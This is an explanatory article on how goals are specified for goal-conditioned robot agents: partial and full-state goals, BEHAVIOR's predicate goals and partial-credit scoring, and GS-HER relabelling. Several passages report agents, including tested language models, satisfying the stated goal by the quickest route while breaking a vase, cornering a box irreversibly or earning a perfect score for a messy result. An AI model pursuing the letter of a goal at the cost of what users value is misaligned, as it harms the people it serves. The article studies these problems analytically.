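# Abstract and partial goals for goal-conditioned agents: features, images and language

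## What a goal tells an agent and what it leaves open

A goal-conditioned agent is a program, often one that controls a robot, that takes a goal as one of its inputs and acts to achieve it. One trained model can pursue many goals, so a user can ask it to put the red block in the corner and then to shut the drawer without retraining it. The user gives the agent a goal specification, which may be numbers (such as coordinates for the block), a photograph of the finished scene, or a sentence. Most specifications are incomplete. For example, many states of a kitchen satisfy "the cup is on the shelf", and the person who asked for it may be happy with some of them and strongly object to others.

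Such agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. At each time step the agent is in a state, which for a robot arm might comprise the angles and speeds of the joints and the position, rotation and speed of every object on the table. The agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and a new state results. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode (one attempt at the task). Most methods also apply a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.60. The discounted total is called the return.

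An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one reward function and therefore one task. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of one agent with many goals to Kaelbling's work in 1993. Early systems trained a separate policy for each goal, though data from one policy could help train the others. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues combined these policies into one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as input, and found that it performed well on goals it had not seen in training. This is the goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), in which the choice of action a depends on the state s and the goal g.

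Each goal still needs a reward, and the simplest one requires only a test for success. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, write S_g for the goal set, which contains every state in which goal g is achieved. The test of whether a state belongs to S_g is the goal predicate. Their agent earns a reward of 1 if its next state is in S_g and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse because the agent earns nothing until it succeeds. Whether the episode ends on success depends on the task. A run through a maze ends when the agent reaches its destination, whereas an agent that balances a pole has to stay in the goal set by keeping the pole up.

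### A goal as a set of states

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as "an equivalence set of world states" that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. For a motor controller with a target speed, all states with that speed are equally good, regardless of the room's temperature, so they belong to the same set. Rolf and Asada also hold that a goal describes a desire but doesn't determine it. The desire comes from an underlying system of rewards or values, and the goal is a compressed description of that system.

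This definition suits an agent that forms goals from its own rewards, but it is less suitable when a person supplies the goal. The agent then has only a description of what the person wants. Every state in the goal set earns the agent a reward of 1, but those states may not be equally good for the person. User value is how good a state is for the person who set the goal, whether or not the specification mentions what makes it good. It can vary a lot within one goal set.

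Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact encoding, which the policy takes as input, paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress and so supplies the reward. Separating the two is useful because the same encoding can be paired with different functions. For example, three coordinates for a cup make a strict goal if the function requires the cup to be within one centimetre of them, and a lax goal if it allows twenty.

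Goal sets vary widely in size. At one extreme, a full-state goal fixes every state variable. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) writes the goal predicate as a function f_g that returns 1 or 0 for each state, and for a full-state goal f_g(s) = 1 only when s = g. A partial goal fixes some state variables and leaves the rest free. The paper gives the example of a point in a plane whose goal fixes the x coordinate but not y. Its robot experiments also use partial goals. The state contains all the joint angles and velocities of a seven-jointed arm, but the goal is three numbers, the desired position of a box or a puck. Any state with the object close enough to that position is a success, which meant within 7 cm when the arm pushed or lifted a box and within 20 cm when it slid a puck across a table. The angle of the elbow at the end is a nuisance variable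 in these tasks, one that does not matter for success.

An abstract goal states a property or relation that many different states can have, such as "the cup is near the plate". It doesn't fix the value of any coordinate, because the cup and the plate could be anywhere as long as they are close to each other. Colas and colleagues collect examples including "sort objects by size" and a request to find a red or wooden object. Whether a goal is abstract or partial depends on which variables describe the state. If those variables included the distance from cup to plate, nearness would be a condition on a single variable.

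An agent that starts out moving at random almost never reaches a state in a small goal set, or even a fairly large one, so the sparse reward gives it nothing to learn from. Hindsight relabelling gets around this by picking a state that the agent did reach in a failed attempt and treating the attempt as if that state had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn something from it about how to hit a net placed there. In a toy problem where the agent must turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, a standard learner managed strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. On the three robot tasks, the learner solved none without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. The procedure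 works for partial and abstract goals as well as for complete states, because reaching a state counts as a success under every goal whose set contains it. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) bases its method on this point.

### One cup, four outcomes

An invented example shows the effect of a sparse reward when the user values some states in the goal set more than others. A robot arm has to move a cup from a drawer to a shelf, and a vase stands directly between them. The specification is "cup on the shelf". Four reachable states satisfy it, since the drawer can be open or closed and the vase broken or intact. The user values the best state at 10 and subtracts 3 if the drawer is left open and 30 if the vase is broken. The episode ends as soon as the cup is on the shelf.

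| State | Vase | Drawer | Steps needed | Value to the user | Agent's return (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | intact | closed | 12 | 10 | 0.54 |
| B | intact | open | 9 | 7 | 0.63 |
| C | broken | closed | 6 | −20 | 0.74 |
| D | broken | open | 5 | −23 | 0.77 |

The last column is 0.95 raised to the number of steps, because the agent receives a single reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by 5% per step. All four states pass the test, so the agent chooses the one it can reach soonest. That is D, the state the user likes least. The calculation doesn't include user value, so the agent chooses the best state in the goal set only if that state happens to be the quickest to reach.

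A weaker discount does not help. At γ = 0.99 the returns are 0.89, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.95, which are closer together but in the same order, and the order is the same for any γ between 0 and 1. Without a discount, if the agent has enough time to reach any of the four states, every return equals 1 and it is indifferent between them. Which one it reaches then depends on details of training, such as which route it found first. The vase may survive, but the user has no reason to count on it. If the episode is limited to eight steps, the agent cannot reach A or B, so only the two states with a broken vase remain.

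Many systems reward speed even without a discount. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a reward of −1 for every step that leaves the agent outside the goal set and 0 once it is inside. On the cup task, reaching state A would give a total reward of −11 and reaching state D would give −4. Speed also raises the total if the episode continues after success and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from arrival onwards. With a limit of 20 steps, D yields 16 and A yields 9. One can design a reward that is indifferent to time, but the standard formulation favours faster arrival. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of test tasks, states the objective as learning to reach any state from any other in the minimum number of time steps.

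When actions can go wrong, the agent won't always choose the quickest way to reach its goal. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the value of a goal as the expectation of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent will take to reach it, so a risk of failure lowers the value of a shortcut. Suppose the arm has a 30% chance of dropping the cup on the direct path past the vase, and dropping it means permanent failure. The returns for C and D fall to 0.51 and 0.54, so the agent goes around the vase to reach B. It spares the vase only because the direct path risks dropping the cup, and if a better gripper later lowers that risk enough, the agent will go back to breaking the vase.

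Hindsight relabelling does not change any of this. Suppose that during training the arm knocks the vase over while attempting something else, and the cup happens to end up on the shelf. Relabelling turns the attempt into an example of success at "cup on the shelf", which is correct under the goal predicate.

The obvious fix is to specify the goal in more detail. With the specification "cup on the shelf, vase intact", only A and B remain in the goal set. The agent now picks B because it takes 9 steps instead of 12, and the user gets 7 points instead of 10. The user can decide whether the remaining 3 points matter, but the yes-or-no test cannot record that A is better than B when both are acceptable. This is one reason some researchers use probability distributions as goals instead.

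### Vases, boxes and corridors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the others. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for knocking it over, but can't do the same for objects they didn't think of.

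Krakovna and colleagues tested a version of this in a gridworld, where the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and a vase stood on the shortest path. With no other reward, the agent hit the vase an average of once per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training. By then it had converged to the optimal policy for its reward, so further training would not have stopped it from hitting the vase.

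*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, measures the gap in a second gridworld, where a box stands in the agent's way. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal cell and loses 1 per step. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while the longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, which subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner. The shorter route earns 45 points by the visible reward and 35 by the hidden score, while the longer route earns 43 by both. A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms that were strong at the time, learned to earn high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to account for anything its reward omits.

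Language models can also miss what an instruction leaves out, even though they have read a good deal about what people want. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same board, with an instruction to navigate to the target efficiently and no mention of the box. Gemini pushed the box into the corner every time. Claude did so in two of three attempts in the median run, for an average of 44 visible points and 38 hidden ones. A prompt to reason step by step did not help either model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "efficiently" implies the short route, and a box marked X on a grid of letters gives a reader little reason to suspect that anyone cares where it ends up. The same models might well have walked around something labelled as a vase.

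In all of these boards, the designers deliberately put the fragile object on the shortest path, so the results confirm the mechanism but cannot show how often it causes damage in an ordinary kitchen.

An experiment by Serris and colleagues shows that what a goal leaves open can matter even without a hidden score or a fragile object. A simulated car drives at constant speed through a maze, following a series of intermediate goals from a planner. The state includes the car's position and heading, but each goal fixes only the position. A car that touches a wall is stuck for the rest of the episode. One agent learned to reach whichever goal came next as quickly as it could, with a discount factor of 0.95. It arrived at the second goal facing in a direction from which it could no longer make the turn, and its success rate over five test destinations levelled off at 20%. Agents whose reward also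 covered later goals reached all five destinations. Like the vase, the heading on arrival is something the goal leaves open and the agent settles in whatever way is fastest, but here the agent itself fails to reach its final destination as a result.

### Asking for too little and for too much

A goal is underspecified if its goal set contains states that the user would not accept or values much less than others. "Cup on the shelf" is underspecified because it allows states in which the vase is broken. Adding "vase intact" removes these unacceptable states, but the goal still allows an open drawer. Whether it is still underspecified depends on how much the user minds that, so the definition has no sharp boundary.

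Instead of adding more conditions, a user could supply all of state A as a full-state goal. An agent that succeeds will then spare the vase and shut the drawer. But a full state also includes the exact angle of every joint in the arm. If the arm puts the cup on the shelf, spares the vase, shuts the drawer and comes to rest ten centimetres to the left of its position in state A, the outcome is still worth 10 to the user, but it does not satisfy the goal predicate. A goal is overspecified when its goal set leaves out states the user would have accepted.

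Researchers still have a good reason to train on full-state goals. As Park and colleagues point out, this makes the training objective fully unsupervised, because any state in the recorded data can serve as a goal and nobody has to decide which variables matter. But it lowers success on manipulation tasks. Vélez García and colleagues took five learning methods and compared ordinary full-state relabelling with a version that trains on many different subsets of the state variables and lets the user choose the subset afterwards. On tasks such as moving a cube to a given place, average success was 24.5% with full-state relabelling and 55.0% with the subset version. Agents trained from the start on exactly the variables in the official success test reached 60.6%. In a simple maze, where the full state contains nothing beyond what the task requires, all three versions scored 47 to 48%, which suggests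 that the surplus variables caused the full-state agents' lower success on the manipulation tasks.

Those percentages are good evidence that specifying too much in a goal lowers the success rate, but they don't measure the harm from specifying too little, because the test omits the same variables as the goal. The benchmark counts an attempt as a success if the objects named in its test are where they should be, whatever happens to the rest of the state. An agent that got the cube into place by sweeping something else off the table would score the same as a careful one.

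A goal can rule out good outcomes and admit bad ones at the same time, so a user cannot avoid both faults just by choosing a middle level of detail. For example, "cup on the shelf, with the elbow at exactly 40 degrees" rules out a good outcome in which the elbow is at 50 degrees, but admits one in which a vase is broken. Both faults depend on which variables the goal fixes. When a goal leaves a variable out, the agent cannot tell from the goal alone whether the user considered it a nuisance variable or never thought it could change. In "cup on the shelf", the user omits the elbow angle for the first reason and the vase for the second, but the goal predicate does not depend on either.

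## One household task specified as coordinates, pictures, sentences or conditions

Setting a table, loading a dishwasher and tidying a bedroom all mean taking a room from one state to another. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a standard task for embodied AI, the study of agents with a physical or simulated body. The room starts in some state s₀, and the robot has to bring it into any one of the acceptable states in a goal set S*. The robot receives a goal specification g and whatever its cameras and other sensors pick up. It doesn't receive S*, which the designer of the experiment uses to judge the result.

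The proposal covers rigid objects and objects with rigid moving parts, such as cabinets. A state is the position and rotation of every object or part in the room. Batra and colleagues deliberately left out cloth, liquids, and anything that requires cutting or melting, so the tasks can include shutting the fridge but not making the bed.

### Five descriptions of a tidy room

The proposal lists five ways to give a robot its goal. The request to put a cup on a shelf shows how they differ.

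For a geometric goal, the user supplies numbers, such as coordinates for the cup's centre of mass, a box that should enclose the cup, or its full position and rotation. Any state that puts the cup close enough to those numbers succeeds. Batra and colleagues note that the numbers probably won't cover every object in the room, so a geometric goal is usually partial. If it gives only the centre of mass, it also leaves the cup's rotation free. They argue that physical constraints often determine such details. For example, a key can only reach the right place in a lock if it is turned the right way. A cup on an open shelf is less constrained and can stand upright or upside down.

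An image goal takes less work, because the user only has to photograph the room in the state they want. A state succeeds if the visible objects match the photograph, and objects not shown can be anywhere out of view. Batra and colleagues call this underspecification. They add that images may be a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another. For example, a closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the cup is in it. They propose choosing the camera angle carefully or supplying a series of images.

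With a language goal, the user supplies a sentence, and any state that fits it counts as success. Batra and colleagues call language "typically underspecified" because several states can fulfil one sentence. One of their examples, "move the chair to the right of the sofa", gives neither a distance nor an angle. Someone also has to write a program that checks whether a state fits the sentence. This is hard because a rule for "on" that works for a cup on a table fails for a clock on a wall. Where no simple rule works, they would accept a neural network trained to recognise the relation. The goal set then contains every state the network classifies as "on", including those it misclassifies.

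An experience goal requires no description. The robot explores the room in its desired state and later has to restore it after someone has made a mess. This only works if the room has already been in that state. The robot also has to work out which differences from the remembered room matter, although Batra and colleagues don't call this kind of goal underspecified. If the newspaper on the table is a day newer, the robot should presumably leave it there. They suggest also showing the robot rooms that are not in the goal state, so that it can learn which features are important.

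A predicate goal is a list of conditions, such as on(cup, shelf), that must all hold at the end. Each predicate is a small program that returns true or false for a given state, for example by comparing the positions of two objects or checking whether a microwave is switched on. Batra and colleagues say that users can specify and evaluate such goals precisely, but concede that the format is not necessarily natural for people. They also propose predicates as a common basis for the other goal formats, since a program could translate a sentence into predicates and then test them.

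Batra and colleagues call a goal underspecified if more than one state satisfies it, even when the user would be equally happy with all of them. Precise predicates remove vagueness, but they don't keep bad states out of the goal set. "On(cup, shelf)" is either true or false in every state of the kitchen, and it can be true in states where the vase is broken.

### Two sausages, two cherries and two trays

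The largest collection of predicate goals for household robots comes from BEHAVIOR, a benchmark introduced by Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021). It began with 100 activities from a United States government survey of how people spend their time, such as cleaning a bathtub and packing lunches. Each activity has a definition in BDDL, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language, which lists the objects involved, the conditions at the start and those that must hold at the end. BDDL describes only states, so it cannot specify how the robot should get from one to the other.

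Some BDDL predicates, such as *cooked* and *stained*, describe one object, and others, such as *ontop* and *inside*, relate two. Definitions combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and with quantifiers, which set how many objects a condition applies to. *Forall* requires the condition of every object in a category, and *exists* of at least one. BDDL adds some less common quantifiers for people without training in logic. *For_n* requires a condition of at least n objects, and *for_pairs* requires that objects from two categories can be matched one to one. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) gives the example of two apples that must go in two different jars. Either apple can go in either jar, so there are two acceptable pairings, and with five of each there would be 120.

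One of the definitions that Srivastava and colleagues print is for serving hors d'oeuvres. At the start, two trays are on a kitchen countertop, two sausages are in the oven and two cherries are in the refrigerator. In ordinary logical notation, the goal has two parts, and both must be true:

- ∃ tray t: (∀ sausage s: ontop(s, t)) ∧ (∀ cherry c: ¬ontop(c, t))
- ∃ tray u: (∀ cherry c: ontop(c, u)) ∧ (∀ sausage s: ¬ontop(s, u))

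In words, one tray must hold all the sausages and no cherries, and another must hold all the cherries and no sausages. If each of the four pieces of food can be on the first tray, on the second or on neither, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. Only two satisfy the goal, with the sausages on one tray and the cherries on the other. Each of these covers infinitely many physical states, because the food can be anywhere on its tray and the trays can be anywhere. Srivastava and colleagues count this as a strength of BDDL. A definition in coordinates would reject many sensible solutions because of irrelevant geometric differences, whereas a condition such as *ontop* accepts them all.

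Srivastava and colleagues hired non-experts to write these definitions, so that the researchers' own ideas of housework would not bias the benchmark. They recruited freelancers in the United States through the website Upwork and paid them $15 per definition. Each freelancer received the name of an activity, chose the relevant rooms and objects, and assembled the conditions from visual blocks in an interface that ensured correct BDDL. They could press a button to check whether a simulator could set up the starting state and whether the goal was achievable. The collection has two definitions for each activity because people understand the same chore differently. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 1,000 activities and added parameters to many objects, such as the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked.

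The interface checks only whether a definition is well formed and achievable. It would catch a goal that no state satisfies, which is the extreme case of overspecification, but not a goal that is too easy to satisfy. Catching that would require showing the freelancer some unexpected states that pass and asking whether they are acceptable.

### Partial credit

Household activities are long, and a robot often finishes only part of one. BEHAVIOR therefore gives partial credit. The scoring program first expands the goal into options, each of which is a list of simple conditions that would together complete the activity. If option Cᵢ contains |Cᵢ| conditions, the score is

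Q = maxᵢ (number of conditions in Cᵢ that are true) / |Cᵢ|.

The program thus computes the fraction of true conditions for every option and keeps the highest. The activity is complete when Q = 1.

For the hors d'oeuvres, each workable option has eight conditions. Four require a piece of food to be on its proper tray, and four require it not to be on the other tray. The second four are already true before the robot moves, so Q starts at 0.5. (Four of the 18 teams in a 2025 competition based on BEHAVIOR scored exactly zero, so the scoring there presumably gives no credit for conditions that are true at the start, or the tasks avoid such conditions.) With both sausages on one tray and the cherries still in the refrigerator, Q rises to 0.75. If the robot then puts the cherries on the same tray, Q falls back to 0.5, the same as for doing nothing. Most hosts would prefer a mixed platter to empty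 trays, but Q gives every condition equal weight.

In the first experiments, Srivastava and colleagues trained SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the 12 simplest activities, using Q as the reward. SAC controlled the robot's movements directly. By the end of training, it had not satisfied a single goal condition in any of the activities.

Robots have improved a great deal since then. In the annual BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams submit policies for a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and the organisers rank them by average Q. In 2026 the robot could rely only on its cameras, depth sensors and joint sensors. The rules allowed one attempt at each starting arrangement, so teams could not pick their best runs, and the final ranking of the top teams used arrangements they had not seen (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026). The table compares the 2025 winner, as listed in the BEHAVIOR Challenge's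 provisional *Challenge Leaderboard*, with the 2026 runner-up, whose system He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Human demonstrations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hidden test arrangements per task | 10 | 20 |
| Time limit, relative to average human time | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Team | Robot Learning Collective (1st) | IF1001 (2nd) |
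| Average Q on hidden tests | 0.260 | 0.615 |
| Tasks fully completed | 12.4% | 41.2% |

The two years used different sets of tasks, but easier tasks probably don't explain the rise. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports an average Q of 0.619 and a completion rate of 41.4% on tasks 0 to 49, which carry over from 2025. The system's developers ran this test themselves on public arrangements, where the 2025 winner had scored 0.261 and 11.2%. General-purpose language models can now compete as well. He and colleagues cite a system built on GPT-6 Astra that completed 37% of the 100 tasks in its developers' own test, with one attempt per task. It used an average of over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task.

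IF1001's failed attempts still earned an average Q of about 0.35, calculated by subtracting the completed tasks from the total. The value of this partial credit depends on the chore. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports an average of 0.700 for both spraying fruit trees and tidying a bathroom. The robot fully completed the spraying in seven attempts out of ten, but the tidying in only two. The other three spraying attempts scored zero, while the bathroom was usually left partly tidy. A householder might well prefer one of these records to the other, but they count equally in the ranking.

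### A perfect score for a bad result

Suppose a robot finishes the hors d'oeuvres with both trays on the kitchen floor, the sausages on one, still raw, and the cherries on the other. The refrigerator door is open, and a fruit bowl that was in the way is lying under the table. Both parts of the goal are true, so Q = 1. BDDL has a predicate for *cooked*, but this definition does not use it. The goal also does not specify where the trays should end up, whereas the lunch-packing definition requires the packed basket to be on the countertop.

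The original benchmark has two other measures that would partly reflect the mess. Kinematic disarrangement measures how far the agent has displaced things, and logical disarrangement measures how many facts about the room it has changed. Both would rise when the fruit bowl fell and when the trays went to the floor, but they would also rise when the robot did what it was asked, because serving food means moving it. Logical disarrangement would even count against a robot that cooked the sausages, since *cooked* would change from false to true. Srivastava and colleagues classify both as measures of efficiency, to be read alongside Q and compared with a human's performance on the same activity. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) used neither, and its secondary measures were time, distance travelled and hand movement. A robot that leaves the trays on the floor may do well on all three.

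Batra and colleagues had proposed a stricter "do no harm" test that a robot must pass to score above zero. The simplest version checks that every object unrelated to the task is still where it was. This would detect the problem with the fruit bowl but not the raw sausages or the trays on the floor, which belong to the task. It would also give zero to a robot that moved a chair aside to reach the oven and left it there, though few householders would mind. Batra and colleagues recognise this and suggest adjusting the test for each object. The designer then has to decide in advance which changes to which objects matter, which is the same judgement that the goal failed to capture.

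The robots in the challenge may produce such results less often than the agents that take the shortest path past a vase. They learn mostly by imitating people who steered the robot by remote control, and people don't usually serve food on the floor, whether or not a condition forbids it. Imitation can therefore teach a policy some of what the goal leaves out. This protection weakens when a team also trains its policy on the policy's own successful attempts, as the 2025 runner-up did. If the goal predicates decide which attempts were successful, training treats careless successes the same as careful ones. The challenge's published scores can't show how often this happens. He and colleagues cite Rasouli and colleagues as one group that measures how safely robots handle objects and what happens to the things around them.

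Some damage also comes from clumsiness, which a better goal would not prevent. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine language models as controllers of a simulated humanoid robot and included an extra dishwasher task with a fragile dish. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that seven of the nine broke the dish at least once, although their instructions said it was fragile.

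The hors d'oeuvres goal would be easy to improve. Its author could add that the sausages must be cooked, the refrigerator closed and the trays on the countertop. But a robot that carried both trays to the dining table, where the guests are more likely to be, would fail the countertop condition. The author could allow either place by writing "countertop or table", but would have to anticipate that the robot might use the table.

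## Choosing which state variables count as the goal

A program that controls a robot usually stores the state as a list of numbers, so a user can write a partial goal by supplying target values and marking which numbers have to match them, without composing conditions such as *ontop*. To get a cup onto a shelf, the user might mark the cup's three coordinates and leave the joint angles, the gripper and the drawer unmarked. Systems that work this way differ in who marks the numbers and in whether anyone can change the marks after training.

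In hindsight experience replay, the researchers chose the goal variables by hand before training. Relabelling requires knowing which goal a reached state would have satisfied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues define a mapping m from states to goals. For the robot arm, m(s) is the position of the box or puck. This choice is fixed after training, so a user cannot ask an agent trained on box positions to turn the box on its side. That would require defining a new kind of goal and training again.

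Park and colleagues used the full state as the goal in OGBench, but they still had to choose which variables count when they wrote the success tests. In the cube tasks, the test measures only how far each cube is from its target position, ignoring the cube's orientation and the pose of the arm. In the mazes, the test ignores the robot's joints. An agent therefore trains to match the full state, but its success depends on only a few variables. The benchmark also has versions of its tasks in which the goal contains only the variables that the test uses. Researchers can use these to find out how much of an algorithm's difficulty comes from working out which parts of a goal matter.

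### Masks as a training aid

Some early work switched goal variables on and off only to make learning easier. Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018), in *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning*, gave a simulated arm the x, y and z coordinates of a target for a block, and masked some of them during training. With z masked, the arm succeeds if the block is in the right place as seen from above, whatever its height. The mask m is a list of 1s and 0s, and the masked goal at time t is

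gₜᵐ = m ⊙ g + (1 − m) ⊙ oₜ

where g is the original goal, oₜ holds the block's current coordinates, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Each masked element of the goal takes its current value, so the arm has always achieved it already.

The masks were meant to let the arm practise on goals that were neither too easy nor too hard, so the program has to estimate how often the arm succeeds under each mask. With n goal variables there are 2ⁿ masks, so three variables give 8 and ten give 1,024. To avoid keeping a record for every mask, Eppe and colleagues assume that success on one coordinate is independent of success on the others. The program then needs only one record per coordinate. If the arm currently gets x right 90% of the time, y 80% and z 30%, the estimate for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%. The program chooses masks more often when their estimated success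 rate is close to a set target. Targets between 10% and 40% worked best.

The masks helped most when the arm had to lift the block to a point above the table. DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous movement, never learned to do this within 300 epochs (rounds of practice and training), and the median run failed even with hindsight relabelling. With masks, the median run learned the task in about 170 epochs without relabelling and about 20 with it. When the arm only had to push the block, masks cut the time from about 110 epochs to 70 without relabelling, but made performance slightly worse with relabelling. These comparisons slightly favour the masks because the researchers had picked the best target success rate for each task beforehand. Andrychowicz and colleagues had succeeded at a similar lifting task without masks, but they started half of their training episodes with the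 box already in the gripper.

Users have no control over these masks. Once training is over, the task is still to bring the block to all three coordinates.

### Every goal that one state satisfies

In Vélez García and colleagues' method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling (GS-HER), the user's request includes the mask. The method relies on a reached state counting as a success under every goal whose set contains it. One of their test environments describes the state with 28 numbers, so a single reached state is an example of success for 2²⁸ − 1 (about 268 million) selections of variables, of which full-state relabelling uses only one.

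A user of GS-HER supplies a reference state g, which holds the target values, and a query q, which is a list of 1s and 0s with one entry per state variable. A 1 makes the variable active, and a 0 tells the agent to treat it as a nuisance variable for this request. The goal set is

G(g, q) = { s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g }

Multiplying by q sets every inactive variable to 0 on both sides, so only the active ones have to match. If every entry of q is 1, the goal is a full-state goal. If q always marks only the box's position, the goal is the kind that Andrychowicz and colleagues chose by hand.

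Measurements of a physical system almost never match exactly, so in practice GS-HER uses a distance:

d_q(s′, g) = (1 / ‖q‖₀) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here ‖q‖₀ is the number of active variables, so d_q is the average squared error over those variables. The state passes if d_q is at most a tolerance ε_q, which can differ between queries.

Suppose the state has four variables: the three coordinates of a cube and how far the gripper is open. The robot reaches (0.40, 0.10, 0.02, 0.9), and the reference state is (0.41, 0.10, 0.02, 0.1). With the query (1, 1, 1, 0), which ignores the gripper, the distance is 0.01² / 3, or about 0.00003. With all four variables active, it is (0.01² + 0.8²) / 4, or about 0.16. At a tolerance of 0.001, the state satisfies the first query but not the second. The reference might come from a moment when the gripper was still closed around the cube, while the robot has since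 let go. For a user who only wanted the cube moved, the goal with all four variables active is overspecified.

Because the distance is an average, close matches on some variables can offset a large error in another. At a tolerance of 0.001, a query with three active variables allows an error of up to 0.055 in one of them if the other two match exactly. With 28 active variables, the limit rises to 0.167. Adding variables to a query can therefore allow a larger error in each one, unless the tolerance is reduced as queries get longer.

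A query can express less than the predicates in BDDL. It can specify a cup's position, but it can require the cup to be near a plate, wherever the plate is, only if the distance between them is a state variable. It also can't express "or". The hors d'oeuvres definition allows the sausages to be on either tray, but a reference state has to place them on one. Each variable either counts or doesn't, so a user can't give one more weight than another, as some probability distributions allow.

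### How GS-HER trains an agent

GS-HER works with a fixed collection of recordings and an existing learning algorithm. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It draws one step from a recording, consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state.
2. It draws a reference state g. When the algorithm is learning which action to take, g is always a later state from the same recording. When it is learning how promising a state is, g is a later state half of the time, a random state from the whole collection 30% of the time and the current state 20% of the time.
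3. It draws a query q.
4. It overwrites the inactive variables in both the current state and the reference state with filler values, and joins the two lists to q. This is the goal input.
5. It applies the success test for g and q, and sets the reward accordingly if the algorithm uses one.
6. It updates the neural network by the algorithm's usual rule.

The filler values remove irrelevant differences from the comparison between state and goal. The policy still receives the complete current state separately, because it needs the arm's joint angles to move the arm sensibly. Vélez García and colleagues let the network learn the filler values, which worked better than using zeros or random numbers.

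The queries chosen in step 3 determine what a user can later ask for. By default, 15% of queries activate every variable and another 15% activate a random subset. The remaining 70% activate one to four blocks of neighbouring variables, each covering 15% to 40% of the list. Nobody has to label the variables, though the method benefits because related numbers are usually stored next to each other. In the environment with 28 variables, a block contains at least four, so a block query never consists of the cube's three coordinates alone. The agent has to learn to handle that request from queries that include the coordinates along with other variables.

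Eppe and colleagues had to estimate a success rate for each of exponentially many masks, which was a problem for them. GS-HER does not track these rates. It uses a single network that takes the query as an input, so the difficulty becomes how well that network generalises from the queries it was trained on.

### Results on OGBench

Vélez García and colleagues tested GS-HER with five learning algorithms. GCBC imitates the recorded actions. CRL learns to tell apart random states and states that follow from an action. GCIVL and GCIQL estimate how valuable a state or action is for reaching the goal. GCDL, which the researchers built as a diagnostic tool, estimates how many steps remain.

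They trained each algorithm with four relabelling schemes. One used full-state goals, and another used only the variables in the official success test, fixed in advance. The other two were versions of GS-HER, one with the default queries and one with queries made of named groups such as "cube position" or "robot pose", which someone has to define. They trained every combination with five random seeds and tested each agent over 300 episodes. At test time, GS-HER received the official variables as its query.

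The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five algorithms from the published results for each task.

| Task | Full state | Variables fixed in advance | GS-HER, default queries | GS-HER, named groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 44.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 88.3 |
| Two cubes | 6.0 | 38.2 | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| Scene with several kinds of object | 21.6 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| All manipulation | 24.5 | 60.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
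| PointMaze | 47.2 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| AntMaze | 55.4 | 80.0 | 49.8 | 68.0 |

On the manipulation tasks, the named groups do no better on average than the default queries, so blocks of neighbouring variables seem good enough there.

GCDL's estimates of the remaining steps help explain why full-state goals do badly. In one successful attempt to move a cube, the estimate of the agent trained on full states stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube reached its target, because the arm, the gripper and the cube's orientation still didn't match the reference. The estimate from GS-HER, with a query for the cube's position, fell as the cube approached the target.

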